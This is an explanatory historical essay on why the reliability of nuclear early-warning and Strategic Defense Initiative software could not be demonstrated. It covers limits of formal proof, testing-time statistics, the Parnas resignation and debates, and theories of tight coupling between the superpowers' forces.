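Borning chose these examples because they were failures, and he did not count the systems that worked, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often well-designed systems fail. They still show that a serious fault can remain undiscovered despite careful design, redundancy and years of good service, which is enough to support an argument about what people can know in advance.

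### What a proof of correctness proves

Formal verification, which computer scientists in the 1980s usually called program verification, is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, a proof can cover every input. In 1985 researchers could verify only programs of up to several hundred lines, but Smith's main objection to verification did not depend on that limit.

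His objection starts from the difference between a specification and a program. A specification describes a result, such as delivering milk to every store by the shortest route, while a program gives the steps, such as driving four blocks north and turning right. A proof of correctness compares these two descriptions, both written by people, and shows that anything that follows the steps will produce the result described.

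Smith used a small example to show how this can go wrong. Suppose a program has to split a number C into two factors, A and B, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. A new specification requires that neither A nor B equal 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

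Here the programmer can see at once that the answer is wrong. A warning system has a more basic problem, in what Smith called the model. Before anyone writes a specification or a program, they have to decide which features of the world matter and ignore the rest. A model of missile attack might include the speed and direction of objects but leave out the moon. Both the specification and the program use the model's terms. A proof can establish that the two agree, but not that the model fits the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Borning adopted the same point and noted that a proof would not have prevented the Thule alarm.

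Two of Borning's cases show that this is a practical problem. The Gemini V spacecraft came down 100 miles from its intended landing point because a programmer had ignored the earth's motion around the sun. In 1979, operators shut down five nuclear reactors after an error was discovered in a program that predicted how well the reactors would survive an earthquake. The program added a set of positive and negative numbers, so that some canceled out, when it should have added their absolute values. Borning was unsure whether to call this an error in the specification or in the program, since there was probably no separate specification.

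Simulation has the same weakness as proof. Engineers can feed a warning system a simulated attack, as NORAD did in 1979, but they base it on the same kind of model as the system. If they have misunderstood what a real attack or crisis would look like, the simulation will contain the same error.

Smith thought designers should try to write better specifications, and he valued proofs partly because attempting one forces people to state their assumptions and often uncovers mistakes. But he doubted that anyone could make a specification complete. Even for a refrigerator, a buyer might list temperature, power, price and volume, and forget to say that it should not throw objects across the room when the door opens. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which computers lacked. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson later went further than Smith in a column that egdaylight quotes,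 writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

In August 1985 McCarthy accused the critics of overstating their argument. He objected that no accepted principle of computer science shows that a mathematically possible program cannot be written and debugged. Parnas, whose essays on missile defense had provoked the complaint, replied in letters that Neumann printed. He said he was making a much weaker claim, that nobody could know with confidence that the program met its specification and that the specification was the right one. This is also the most defensible form of Borning's argument. A warning system might be free of dangerous errors, but its owners could not establish this before they had to rely on it.

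### How long a test would have to run

Use alone builds confidence in a system's reliability slowly. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures a year. The chance that it runs for t years without failing is e^(−λt). If λ equals 3/t, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5 percent, and it is smaller for any higher rate. So after t years without a failure, an observer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/t. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once a century on average, the observer would need about 300 years without a failure.

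Manufacturers of ordinary products shorten such tests by running many copies at once. Thirty copies could provide 300 years of experience in ten years. But the United States had only one missile warning system, and extra copies that received the same data would have missed the same problems, including the one caused by the moon.

The United States never launched missiles because of a false warning between 1960, when the Thule radar was new, and 1987, when Borning's article appeared. For those 27 years, the formula gives an upper bound of 3/27, or one mistaken launch every nine years. The true rate may have been thousands of times lower, but the absence of an accident cannot show that. Even this bound is optimistic, because it treats 27 years of changing equipment and mostly calm relations as a single test under constant conditions. No one could have checked Marsh's figure of more than 19,000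 years by observation, either.

Two papers from 1993 analyzed this problem for software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

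Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with a different argument. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program survives for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so a program that has worked for ten years has an even chance of working for ten more.

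Removing errors as they appear is more efficient than just waiting, but not efficient enough. Littlewood and Strigini gave figures from the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time to failure. By the 130th, the ratio was 70. Testers find the errors that cause frequent failures early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Finding any particular one of these is nearly hopeless, but a system with thousands of them would still fail fairly often.

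Butler and Finelli made the same point with an experimental program. Between the first correction and the sixth, its failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If that trend had continued, programmers would have needed to remove 23 errors to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years.

Redundancy greatly lowers a system's calculated failure rate if the redundant parts fail independently. If three teams write separate versions of a program and each version fails once in a million runs, a system that takes a majority vote would fail about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that this figure depends entirely on independence, and that testing for independence at such low rates takes as long as testing the whole system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions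 of one program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too.

A good record on earlier projects adds a little confidence in the next one. If a method of building software has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

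These calculations have two important limits. Butler and Finelli noted that engineers can test some slow systems much faster than real time. If a program needs only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, they could test it to even the one-in-a-billion standard in little more than a year. A warning system processes sensor data continuously, so engineers cannot speed up its tests this way. More fundamentally, the test inputs must resemble the real ones in kind and frequency, and nobody had a record of what the sensors would report during a nuclear crisis.

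The calculations also leave out everything people know about a system apart from how long it has run. Littlewood and Strigini allowed that an observer may begin with good reasons for confidence, but showed that for very high reliability these reasons must supply nearly all of it. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long. The officials did have reasons, such as the independent sensors and the officers' training. Confidence in the system therefore rested on these reasons, which the statistics do not refute, and the years without an accident added little to it.

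### What Borning conceded

Borning thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. His reasons were largely the same as the officials': human judgment and confirmation by a second kind of sensor. He also agreed with them that missile warning needed computers. Later retellings of the false alerts often omit these concessions.

In his conclusion, he wrote that a nuclear war caused by an isolated computer or operator error was "probably not a primary risk", at least compared with other dangers. He was more afraid of a combination of events, such as an international crisis, a faulty design, a human error, and alerts on each side that provoked the other.

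Borning largely agreed with Hart and Goldwater about the events themselves, but disagreed with them about whether the safeguards that worked in peacetime would also work in a crisis. Officers in 1960 and 1980 dismissed false warnings partly because they had no reason to expect an attack. Officers in a crisis would have such a reason and would be less willing to blame the computer. The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could not show who was right, because none happened during a confrontation in which officers were expecting war.

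### The objection from airliners

An obvious objection is that if a lack of proof is a reason not to rely on a computer, nobody should fly, because modern airliners also depend on software that no one can test to the required standard.

Martin Moore, a software analyst who worked on military systems, put a similar objection to Parnas in the second issue of the RISKS Digest. Moore had written most of the central software that the safety staff at Cape Canaveral used to destroy rockets that strayed toward populated areas. A full test would have required blowing up a rocket on purpose. A failure to act could kill thousands of people, and a false command could destroy a space shuttle with its crew. Moore judged the risk of failure acceptably low, though he did not claim it was zero. He also warned that if the best engineers refused to work on such systems, worse engineers would build them.

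The objection is largely right about airliners, since society accepts software in them whose reliability nobody has demonstrated to the standard it demands of other parts. Regulators required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight, but Littlewood and Strigini noted that this number excluded software faults. The guidelines for certifying aircraft software set no such figure for errors because their writers found no method of estimating them that they trusted enough. The guidelines prescribed good practice and documentation instead. A later standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, did not rely on reliability predictions for the same reason.

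But airliners gain experience in a way that a nuclear warning system cannot. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If the software never failed catastrophically in that time, the record would show a failure rate below about three in 100 million hours. That falls well short of one in a billion, but it is evidence from the storms and emergencies that the software has to handle. Manufacturers can also base each new design closely on one that has already worked. A warning system gains its experience in peacetime and may face the conditions that matter most only once.

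The consequences of a software error also differ. If software brings down an airliner, investigators can find the fault and airlines can ground the rest of the fleet. Engineers can likewise correct a fault in one of Moore's rockets after it fails. After an accidental nuclear war, there might be nobody left to correct the error. Borning demands a higher standard because of this difference, so accepting the risk of flying does not commit anyone to accepting the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

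This answer has a weakness, because the warning system can also fail by missing a real attack. A government cannot avoid the risk by switching the computers off, and it might reasonably keep a system it cannot prove reliable if the alternative is no warning at all. Borning's argument counts against policies that are safe only if the system never fails, not against having a warning system. Of these policies, launch on warning concerned him most.

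Engineers in other fields already had a way to limit the danger from software they could not fully trust. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed in tests. Designers had to make the plant safe by other means, such as separate protective systems. Applied to missile warning, the same approach would mean giving people independent information and time to use it, so that a false alarm does little harm.

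Officials believed the United States had already done this by leaving the decision to people. Smith thought putting a person in charge was not enough, because a person also reasons from an incomplete picture of the world, and one who has only seconds to decide can do little better than a machine. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

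## The dispute over Strategic Defense Initiative software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". NORAD's computers only had to report an attack, but those of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would have to help stop one, and so quickly that people could do little more than give permission. The argument about reliability moved from NORAD's warning system, which had been in use for years, to a defense that nobody had yet designed.

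### What the software had to do

James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led the Pentagon's study of whether such a defense was feasible. *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study* lists battle management, communications and data processing as one of the study's six areas. Battle management meant deciding which weapons should fire at which targets, and when.

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*, a report from a panel of computer experts to SDI's director, divides a missile's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, the missile is large, fragile and easy to see because its engine is burning. It then releases a "bus" that sends about ten warheads, and possibly many decoys, along separate paths. Those from an intercontinental missile coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Without air to slow them, the light decoys are hard to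 tell from the heavy warheads until both reenter the atmosphere, when the defense may have only 40 seconds left.

The boost phase was the best time to attack missiles, and Borning wrote that the defense would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. It would have to work out where the attack came from and where it was going, track everything in flight, pick out the warheads, aim its weapons and check whether each shot had destroyed its target. Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, gives the possible scale as thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys.

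Most of the orbiting weapons would be out of range during a Soviet launch. A weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometers covers about 2.5 percent of the earth's surface, so if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one spot, only 2.5 percent of the weapons could reach them during the boost phase. Launches spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers would raise the share to about 10 percent. With so few weapons in range, designers were reluctant to let two fire at the same missile, and early plans tried to prevent this by giving every part of the system a complete record of all the targets.

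Fletcher's team estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper defending the program, gives a later official estimate of 20 to 40 million lines for the whole system and notes other estimates as high as 100 million. None of these figures was firm, because nobody had chosen the sensors and weapons the software would control.

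### Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, had worked for years on software for the US Navy, including a program for the A-7 attack aircraft. In 1985 he joined the panel that became the Eastport Study Group. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), in the *New York Times*, reported that the panel had nine members and paid them $1,000 a day. Parnas attended its first meeting and resigned on 28 June, submitting eight short essays with his resignation. He said he had no general objection to weapons development.

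In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) began with a mathematical difference between software and other engineering products. Continuous functions describe most traditional products, so a slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly further. An engineer can test the beam under a few loads and trust the results for the loads in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different result, so a successful test provides much less evidence about untested cases. A tiny change had already had a large effect at NORAD, where a failed chip produced one wrong digit that turned a report of no missiles into a report of 200.

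Computer hardware also has a huge number of states, but it consists largely of copies of a few small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software lacks this repetition. Programmers can divide it into small modules and analyze each one, but Parnas thought no one could fully grasp all the ways the modules of a large system might interact.

Programmers make much software usable by trial and error. They correct a program until they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy their managers, and users discover the remaining errors. Parnas argued that six properties of SDI's software would make this approach useless or much harder.

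The Soviet Union could change the behavior of its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Programmers base the rules for recognizing targets and filtering out noise on assumptions about those targets, so a surprise could expose "subtle but fatal errors". The attack might also destroy or jam an unpredictable part of the defense. Parnas had seen programs cope with broken parts only under four conditions, none of which would hold in a nuclear attack: engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

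To make sure that a program will meet its deadlines, programmers often work out a schedule for the heaviest load it could face. Nobody could calculate the worst case for SDI, because the load depended on how many objects the enemy launched and the computing power depended on how many machines survived.

No one could rehearse the battle realistically or repair the software during it. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. In his view, military software became reliable only through such repairs. The last property was the system's size and constant change. It would have to connect many weapons and sensors, most with large programs of their own that contractors would keep modifying.

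Commander James Offutt, the SDI official who received the resignation letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current methods would not produce reliable programs. But he said SDI was a research program whose purpose was to find better methods. Offutt was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

In 1977 Navy managers asked Parnas to write a second version of one of their programs using techniques that academics recommended, such as writing complete requirements before starting the design. The work should have taken two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The techniques reduced errors without eliminating them, and they depended on experience with similar systems, which did not exist for SDI.

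Parnas did not expect much from other research either. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes a program from a specification, still required someone to write a trustworthy specification. Mathematical proof had the same weakness. In 20 years, Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure. He wrote that artificial intelligence offered "no magic technology". Parnas, who described himself as "not a modest man", wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change this.

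Parnas's last essay addressed colleagues who agreed that the software was impossible but wanted the funding to continue because it might pay for useful research. He questioned whether this was honest toward the public and said the Pentagon was bad at choosing research anyway. He also wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the program went on. John McCarthy, the artificial intelligence researcher, accused the critics of exaggerating their expertise to help the campaign against SDI, but neither his charge nor Parnas's affects the technical argument.

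### Lin's analysis

Herbert Lin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took a similar position in 1985. He told reporters that the basic lesson of experience was that "no program works the first time". His article *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* appeared in Scientific American that December, under the more cautious warning that reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible".

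According to Adams, when SDI's supporters pointed out that experts had wrongly called many past inventions impossible, Lin replied that this did not make every supposedly impossible thing possible. He argued that the history of other large systems suggested Americans should have very little confidence in a system that no single person could understand, nobody could certify as free of errors and nobody could test in operation.

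Even the purpose of the software was hard to state exactly. Adams gives the example of a Soviet missile heading for a target in East Germany, then a Soviet ally. Programmers would have to decide in advance whether an American defense should shoot it down, and the software would also have to handle cases they had not thought of.

### A defense with less coordination

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, delivered its report in December 1985. Its chairman was Danny Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. The group concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years, so people often cite its report as the official answer to Parnas.

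But the panel agreed with him on many points. It called battle management and communications "the paramount strategic defense problem", accepted that the software would contain errors, and did not expect automatic programming, mathematical proof or artificial intelligence to be sufficient. It also rejected the designs SDI's contractors had shown it. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as a detail that would account for less than five percent of the cost. The panel thought their designs required software too sophisticated to build successfully or test adequately.

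The panel proposed changing the design of the defense to simplify the software. It wanted a hierarchy of small "battle groups", each with a few sensors and weapons, that could fight independently, rather than one system that coordinated every shot. A group over a launch site might update its own picture of the missiles every hundredth of a second, but send only a summary to higher levels, which could manage with an update every second or so. Missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so a weapon has no immediate use for details about targets far out of range.

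The panel contrasted missile defense with a bank, whose computers must agree on every transaction because a single missing payment makes the accounts wrong. A missile defense does not need perfect records. If radiation from a nuclear explosion wiped one satellite's memory, the others could carry on while it rebuilt its records from new sensor readings.

Uncoordinated weapons would waste some ammunition, since two might fire at the same target. But the panel's preliminary simulations of the boost phase suggested that they would need only about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated weapons to destroy the same number of missiles. The panel thought extra weapons were well worth buying if they made the software easier to write and test.

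The panel also argued that if battle groups were independent, engineers could test them one at a time and infer how the whole defense would perform. Nobody had tested the whole American nuclear force at once either, but if a missile had hit its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners could expect about 80 percent of such missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

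This inference requires the groups to fail independently, which physical separation alone does not ensure. Suppose a defense has 100 groups, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 90 will work, and the chance that 20 or more fail is about one in 500. If they all share a flaw that disables them in one attack out of ten, the average is still 90 working groups, but in that one attack none works. Tests of single groups might give the same result in both cases. The panel proposed reducing this danger by having different manufacturers supply different hardware and software, but every group would still face the same enemy and decoys and share any mistaken assumptions about them.

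Borning, citing Parnas, replied that a battle group that could fight alone would have to perform all the functions of the whole system, so its software would still be complex and impossible to test realistically. He also argued that the groups would not really be independent. They would have to exchange data to track objects and identify decoys, and when one group destroyed a warhead, the resulting noise could confuse another group's sensors. Only a realistic battle could show whether engineers had understood these interactions.

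The panel partly conceded the second point. It wanted to keep some coordination while the warheads coasted through space, to prevent too many of them from reaching the same area at once. It admitted that this software would be difficult to test directly, so simulation would have to take the place of tests. The decentralized design was an improvement because it contained many errors that might otherwise have disabled the whole system, but it did not provide the battle experience that Parnas considered necessary.

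### The debate at MIT

CPSR brought the two sides together at MIT in 1985 to debate whether the computing requirements of "Star Wars" could be met. Cohen and Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who had also served on the panel, argued that they could, against Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist. Michael Dertouzos, the moderator, told the audience that SDI's planners wanted a consistent database spread over many computers. Some people laughed, because keeping distant computers in agreement during fast-moving events is so hard. The panel's design had largely dropped this requirement.

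*"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) reconstructed the arguments from video recordings for use in teaching. Seitz argued that engineers understood hierarchies well, that a hierarchy suited the flow of information and the physical layout of the defense, and that it divided the software into parts that were easier to build and test. Parnas replied that people should be able to trust the defense as much as they trust their car to start when they turn the key. He said the main difficulties were the unknown specification, the lack of realistic tests and the lack of time for repairs, so his argument did not depend on the program's size.

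Cohen cited the space shuttle's software as a large, complex system that worked. Parnas answered that NASA could delay a launch until the last second, but the president could not ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war. Bowyer later compared SDI with a chess program, a telephone exchange, the shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet. Each of these systems had some of the features that made SDI difficult, such as an intelligent opponent or a need for instant response, but only SDI had all of them.

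Bowyer thought that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it. In his summary, Parnas said that the system could not be tested, and Seitz replied that it could be built. This is a little unfair to Seitz, whose design was meant partly to make testing easier. But Seitz did not show how testing the parts could reveal what the whole system would do against an opponent trying to surprise it.

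### The comparison with the telephone network

McCarthy used a different example, the program AT&T used when the country changed to electronic telephone switching. In *Computing for SDI*, a set of notes and drafts from July 1985, he wrote that the program had worked when it was turned on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. His *Statement on SDI*, drafted that August, gave its length as close to 50 million lines. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, also thought the telephone network had demonstrated most of the essential features of SDI's battle management.

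McCarthy was responding partly to Anthony Ralston, a computer scientist who had told *Science* that there was no prospect of writing 10 million correct lines of code. The telephone network was a good answer to that objection because it showed that a program of that size could give good service even if not every line was correct. But Parnas accepted that the network was reliable, and his argument did not depend on size. He told a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that engineers can build reliable software when they know its requirements and can predict the conditions in which it will run.

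The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study from the research arm of Congress, examined the question at length. Adams reprints the office's comparison of SDI with the telephone network and with Safeguard, an American missile defense of the 1970s:

| What makes a system dependable | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hard use | Yes | No | No |
| Operating conditions that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
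| Failures that cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that do not keep changing | Yes | Yes | No |
| An earlier system that engineers understand well | Yes | Yes | No |
| A simple design | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| A disciplined development process | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Designers and maintenance staff at Bell Laboratories also contradicted McCarthy's account of how the network had become reliable. They wrote to Congress that, despite rigorous tests, new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it is first added to the network. Telephone engineers could tolerate this because a caller who loses a connection can dial again.

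The Heritage Foundation added military examples in its paper. It put the software of Aegis, a naval air defense system, at about 16 million lines and that of the computers at Cheyenne Mountain at more than 46 million. It also described Delta 180, an SDI experiment of September 1986 in which a spacecraft tracked and rammed a rocket. Programmers wrote about a million lines of code for the experiment in six months, and the code worked perfectly the first time. This was a strong counterexample to Lin's rule that no program works perfectly the first time, but it was less useful as a test of a defense in war, since nobody was trying to defeat the spacecraft.

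Cheyenne Mountain was an awkward choice, since its computers had sent out the false alerts. They showed that the military could operate a very large body of software and still be surprised by what it did.

### What the NORAD alerts contributed

The false alerts offered little evidence about whether a defense could hit its targets. They mattered because, as Borning pointed out, SDI could also fail by activating in response to a false alarm.

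During the NORAD alerts, officers took about two to six minutes to judge the warnings false. In 90 seconds they might have become suspicious, but they could hardly have consulted one another and reached a decision.

Waiting longer would make a real attack much harder to stop, because each missile that survived the boost phase could release ten warheads and many decoys. Requiring more evidence before the defense fired would make accidental activation less likely but a late response more likely. NORAD had faced a less severe version of this choice, since its officers could usually wait for radar to confirm an attack by land-based missiles.

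Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, SDI's director, suggested to Congress that important parts of the defense be put under automatic control only during a crisis. A fault outside a crisis, like NORAD's on 3 June 1980, could not then have activated them. Borning objected that a crisis was the worst possible time for an accidental activation. Because the automatic controls would have been off in peacetime, years without an accident would also have given little evidence about what would happen when they were on.

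The Heritage Foundation argued that the danger was imaginary. It said a human commander would have to authorize the system to open fire and could shut it down. If the system started by accident, the interceptors had no explosive warheads and would burn up if they fell toward the earth, and lasers in space could do little damage on the ground.

Borning had already agreed that activating the defense by mistake would be less serious than launching a nuclear missile, but he gave three reasons to worry about it. Some of the weapons under study used nuclear explosions to power X-ray lasers. Others would have been launched on missiles from submarines, and the Soviet Union might have mistaken them for an attack. The defense would also have been connected to the rest of America's nuclear forces, so activating it could have put them on alert. Only the third reason applied to the small, non-nuclear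 interceptors that the Heritage Foundation favored in 1989.

The Eastport Study Group suggested attaching an estimate of uncertainty to each important number as a partial safeguard against false data. The system might report 600 launches, plus or minus 4, if several independent estimates agreed, but plus or minus 400 if sensor readings conflicted, in which case commanders would know to doubt the figure. This could have helped in June 1980, when the command posts were seeing different numbers. It would have helped less against false but consistent data, like those of the simulated attack in November 1979, unless the system also compared them with sensor readings.

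### How good was good enough?

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist known for his writing on why large software projects fail, saw no reason why existing technology could not produce the software that SDI required. He also asked how good the system had to be. In Adams's example, a defense that stopped 99.9 percent of 10,000 warheads would still let ten through.

Parnas took Reagan's words literally. Nuclear weapons would be obsolete only if the United States could rely on the defense enough to live without them, and this required extremely high confidence that it would work the first time. In a reply to Brooks, he wrote that for the system to be good enough, "we must know that the system will not fail catastrophically", but he did not insist on an error-free program.

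Cohen set a different goal and thought that any progress toward a missile defense would be a major accomplishment. His panel expected the first deployments to help by making Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, even though the defense would not be nearly perfect. By 1988 SDI's managers had divided the program into three phases along similar lines, and only the last was supposed to eliminate the threat from ballistic missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the first phase might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet land-based warheads to "a modest fraction" of them.

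The lack of a realistic test matters much less for the more modest goal. Soviet planners could not test the American defense either, and a cautious planner would not risk the country's survival on the chance of a hidden software error. McCarthy added that Soviet decoys and other countermeasures would depend on computer programs that were equally hard to debug. The Heritage Foundation accused the critics of a double standard, since the United States had never rehearsed a full nuclear attack but still relied on its missiles to deter one.

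The comparison with missiles is fair for deterrence. But cautious Soviet planners would assume that the defense worked and might build more missiles to overwhelm it, while cautious American planners would have to assume that it might fail and keep their own missiles. A defense that nobody could trust might still have strengthened deterrence, but it could not have fulfilled Reagan's promise to replace it.

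The office concluded in 1988 that there was a significant probability that the software would suffer a catastrophic failure the first time it was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of 90 percent or more of the system's performance. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that newspapers had misread "significant" as "likely", when it meant large enough to take seriously. Parnas and Seitz had served on the office's advisory panel, although membership did not mean that they endorsed the report.

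The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. McCarthy thought the critics had no scientific basis for predicting failure. Parnas thought anyone who asked the country to depend on the system had to give good reasons for trusting it. A government can reasonably pay for research that may fail, as Offutt argued, and for that decision the burden falls on those who call the goal impossible. But it would need positive evidence that the defense worked before giving up its other means of preventing war, and none of SDI's supporters explained how to get enough such evidence.

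### The authority of the software argument and the end of SDI

Programmers had raised similar objections to missile defense in 1969, with much less effect. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), the historian Rebecca Slayton attributes their greater influence in the 1980s to the growth of software engineering as a discipline. Physicists had long been able to impress officials with calculations based on accepted laws, such as how far a radar could see. Computer experts had practical experience but few agreed rules or examples to persuade outsiders. By the 1980s they had produced studies on why large programs ran late and contained errors, so they could present the risks of software as expert knowledge instead of personal opinion.

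Slayton's account helps explain why Parnas received so much attention, though his military work and dramatic resignation surely helped too. Congress ordered the Office of Technology Assessment's study in the legislation for fiscal year 1986 and specifically asked whether anyone could meet SDI's software requirements.

SDI's managers moved toward the kind of design the Eastport Study Group had recommended. By 1989 they were studying Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors and computer. The Heritage Foundation cited private estimates that the whole system would need only 700,000 lines of code. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the program's aim to stopping limited attacks. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave up the space-based interceptors and renamed the organization that ran SDI.

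Some supporters credit SDI with helping to bring down the Soviet Union by drawing it into an expensive competition. Bowyer notes that this could be true even if the defense would never have worked. The United States did not deploy any of the large space-based systems that Parnas and Seitz had argued about, so their claims about the software were never tested.

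## The systems view: tight coupling between warning and forces

The dispute over SDI was mainly about whether its software would work. During the same years, several social scientists and mathematicians studied a danger that would remain even if all the software worked. American and Soviet forces watched each other and reacted to what they saw, so one side could take the other's reaction as a warning. These writers were more interested in how far the effects of the June 1980 chip failure had spread than in the failure itself.

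### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied much of their vocabulary in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, whose central case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they rarely happen. Such accidents require two conditions.

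One is complex interaction. *When Accidents Are Normal*, a commentary on the book, quotes Perrow's definition: a component can affect others "outside the normal production sequence", whether or not the designers intended it. An assembly line lacks this property because, as Perrow explained in *Accidents, Normal*, a failure in the middle of the line does not interact unexpectedly with other parts.

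The other condition is tight coupling, which Perrow defined as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a health agency's note on the book, adds that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has started. Complexity makes it hard for operators to understand what is going wrong, and tight coupling leaves them little time to find out. Some systems meet only one of these conditions. A university is complex, but its departments can absorb one another's mistakes, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy for engineers to understand.

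The June 1980 alert involved both complex interaction and tight coupling. A faulty chip turned a routine line test into a report of 200 missiles, and the bombers had so little time to escape that SAC's duty controller ordered crews to start their engines before anyone had found the fault.

Perrow's chart of technologies puts military early warning among the complex and tightly coupled systems, along with nuclear plants. But Financial Cryptography's *Normal Accident Theory* (2004), which reprints extracts from an article about the book, reports that he also saw strengths in early warning, using it as an example of independent, redundant systems that give operators plenty of information. The direct sensor feeds and conference calls gave officers some slack, which they used in 1979 and 1980. Other writers considered whether that slack would last through a crisis.

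### One side's alert is the other's warning

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, applied the idea of coupling to both countries' forces at once. In his 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, he feared that the preparations for controlling a nuclear war could make one more likely. The usual discussion instead assumed, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, that the danger lay with national leaders and that their prudence could contain it.

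Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, accepted much of the official case. He thought a single failure was very unlikely to start a war in peacetime, and less likely than 25 years earlier because the military had added so many checks. But he thought no design could protect against every combination of errors, especially while forces were on alert.

He called the shift from loose to tight coupling the greatest change in nuclear forces in 25 years. An ordinary army can sacrifice one unit to save the rest, but nuclear commanders cannot treat a small threat so calmly, because one submarine might destroy many of their bombers or kill the country's leaders. They therefore rely on immediate warning, central direction and prearranged responses, so a small disturbance can spread very quickly.

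In June 1980 a fault in Colorado led about 100 B-52 crews to prepare for takeoff and sent a command aircraft into the air over Hawaii. Borning wrote that commanders also raised the readiness of land-based missile crews and notified submarines. Bracken believed that if the alert had lasted a little longer, the bombers would have flown to positions over the Arctic and warnings would have gone to American units from Korea to Germany. This is conjecture, since the officers already doubted the data. Bracken also wrote that American missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher level of alert in November 1979, but Brown's memorandum to Carter contradicts this.

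Bracken's larger argument was that the two superpowers' forces had in effect become a single system, although nobody had designed them as one. By the 1980s each side could detect many of the other's military movements almost at once, and could even monitor the other's warning and intelligence systems. Neither could be sure what a movement meant, so each had reason to take precautions, which the other might then see as a threat.

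Bracken gave an example from April 1978, when two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. SAC raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show the Soviet Union that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this quickly, and the submarines soon went back to their usual patrol areas. The two forces were coupled, but in this case the coupling calmed things down. Bracken argued that in peacetime each side can see that the other has taken only a few precautions, but that this reassurance disappears once many units are moving.

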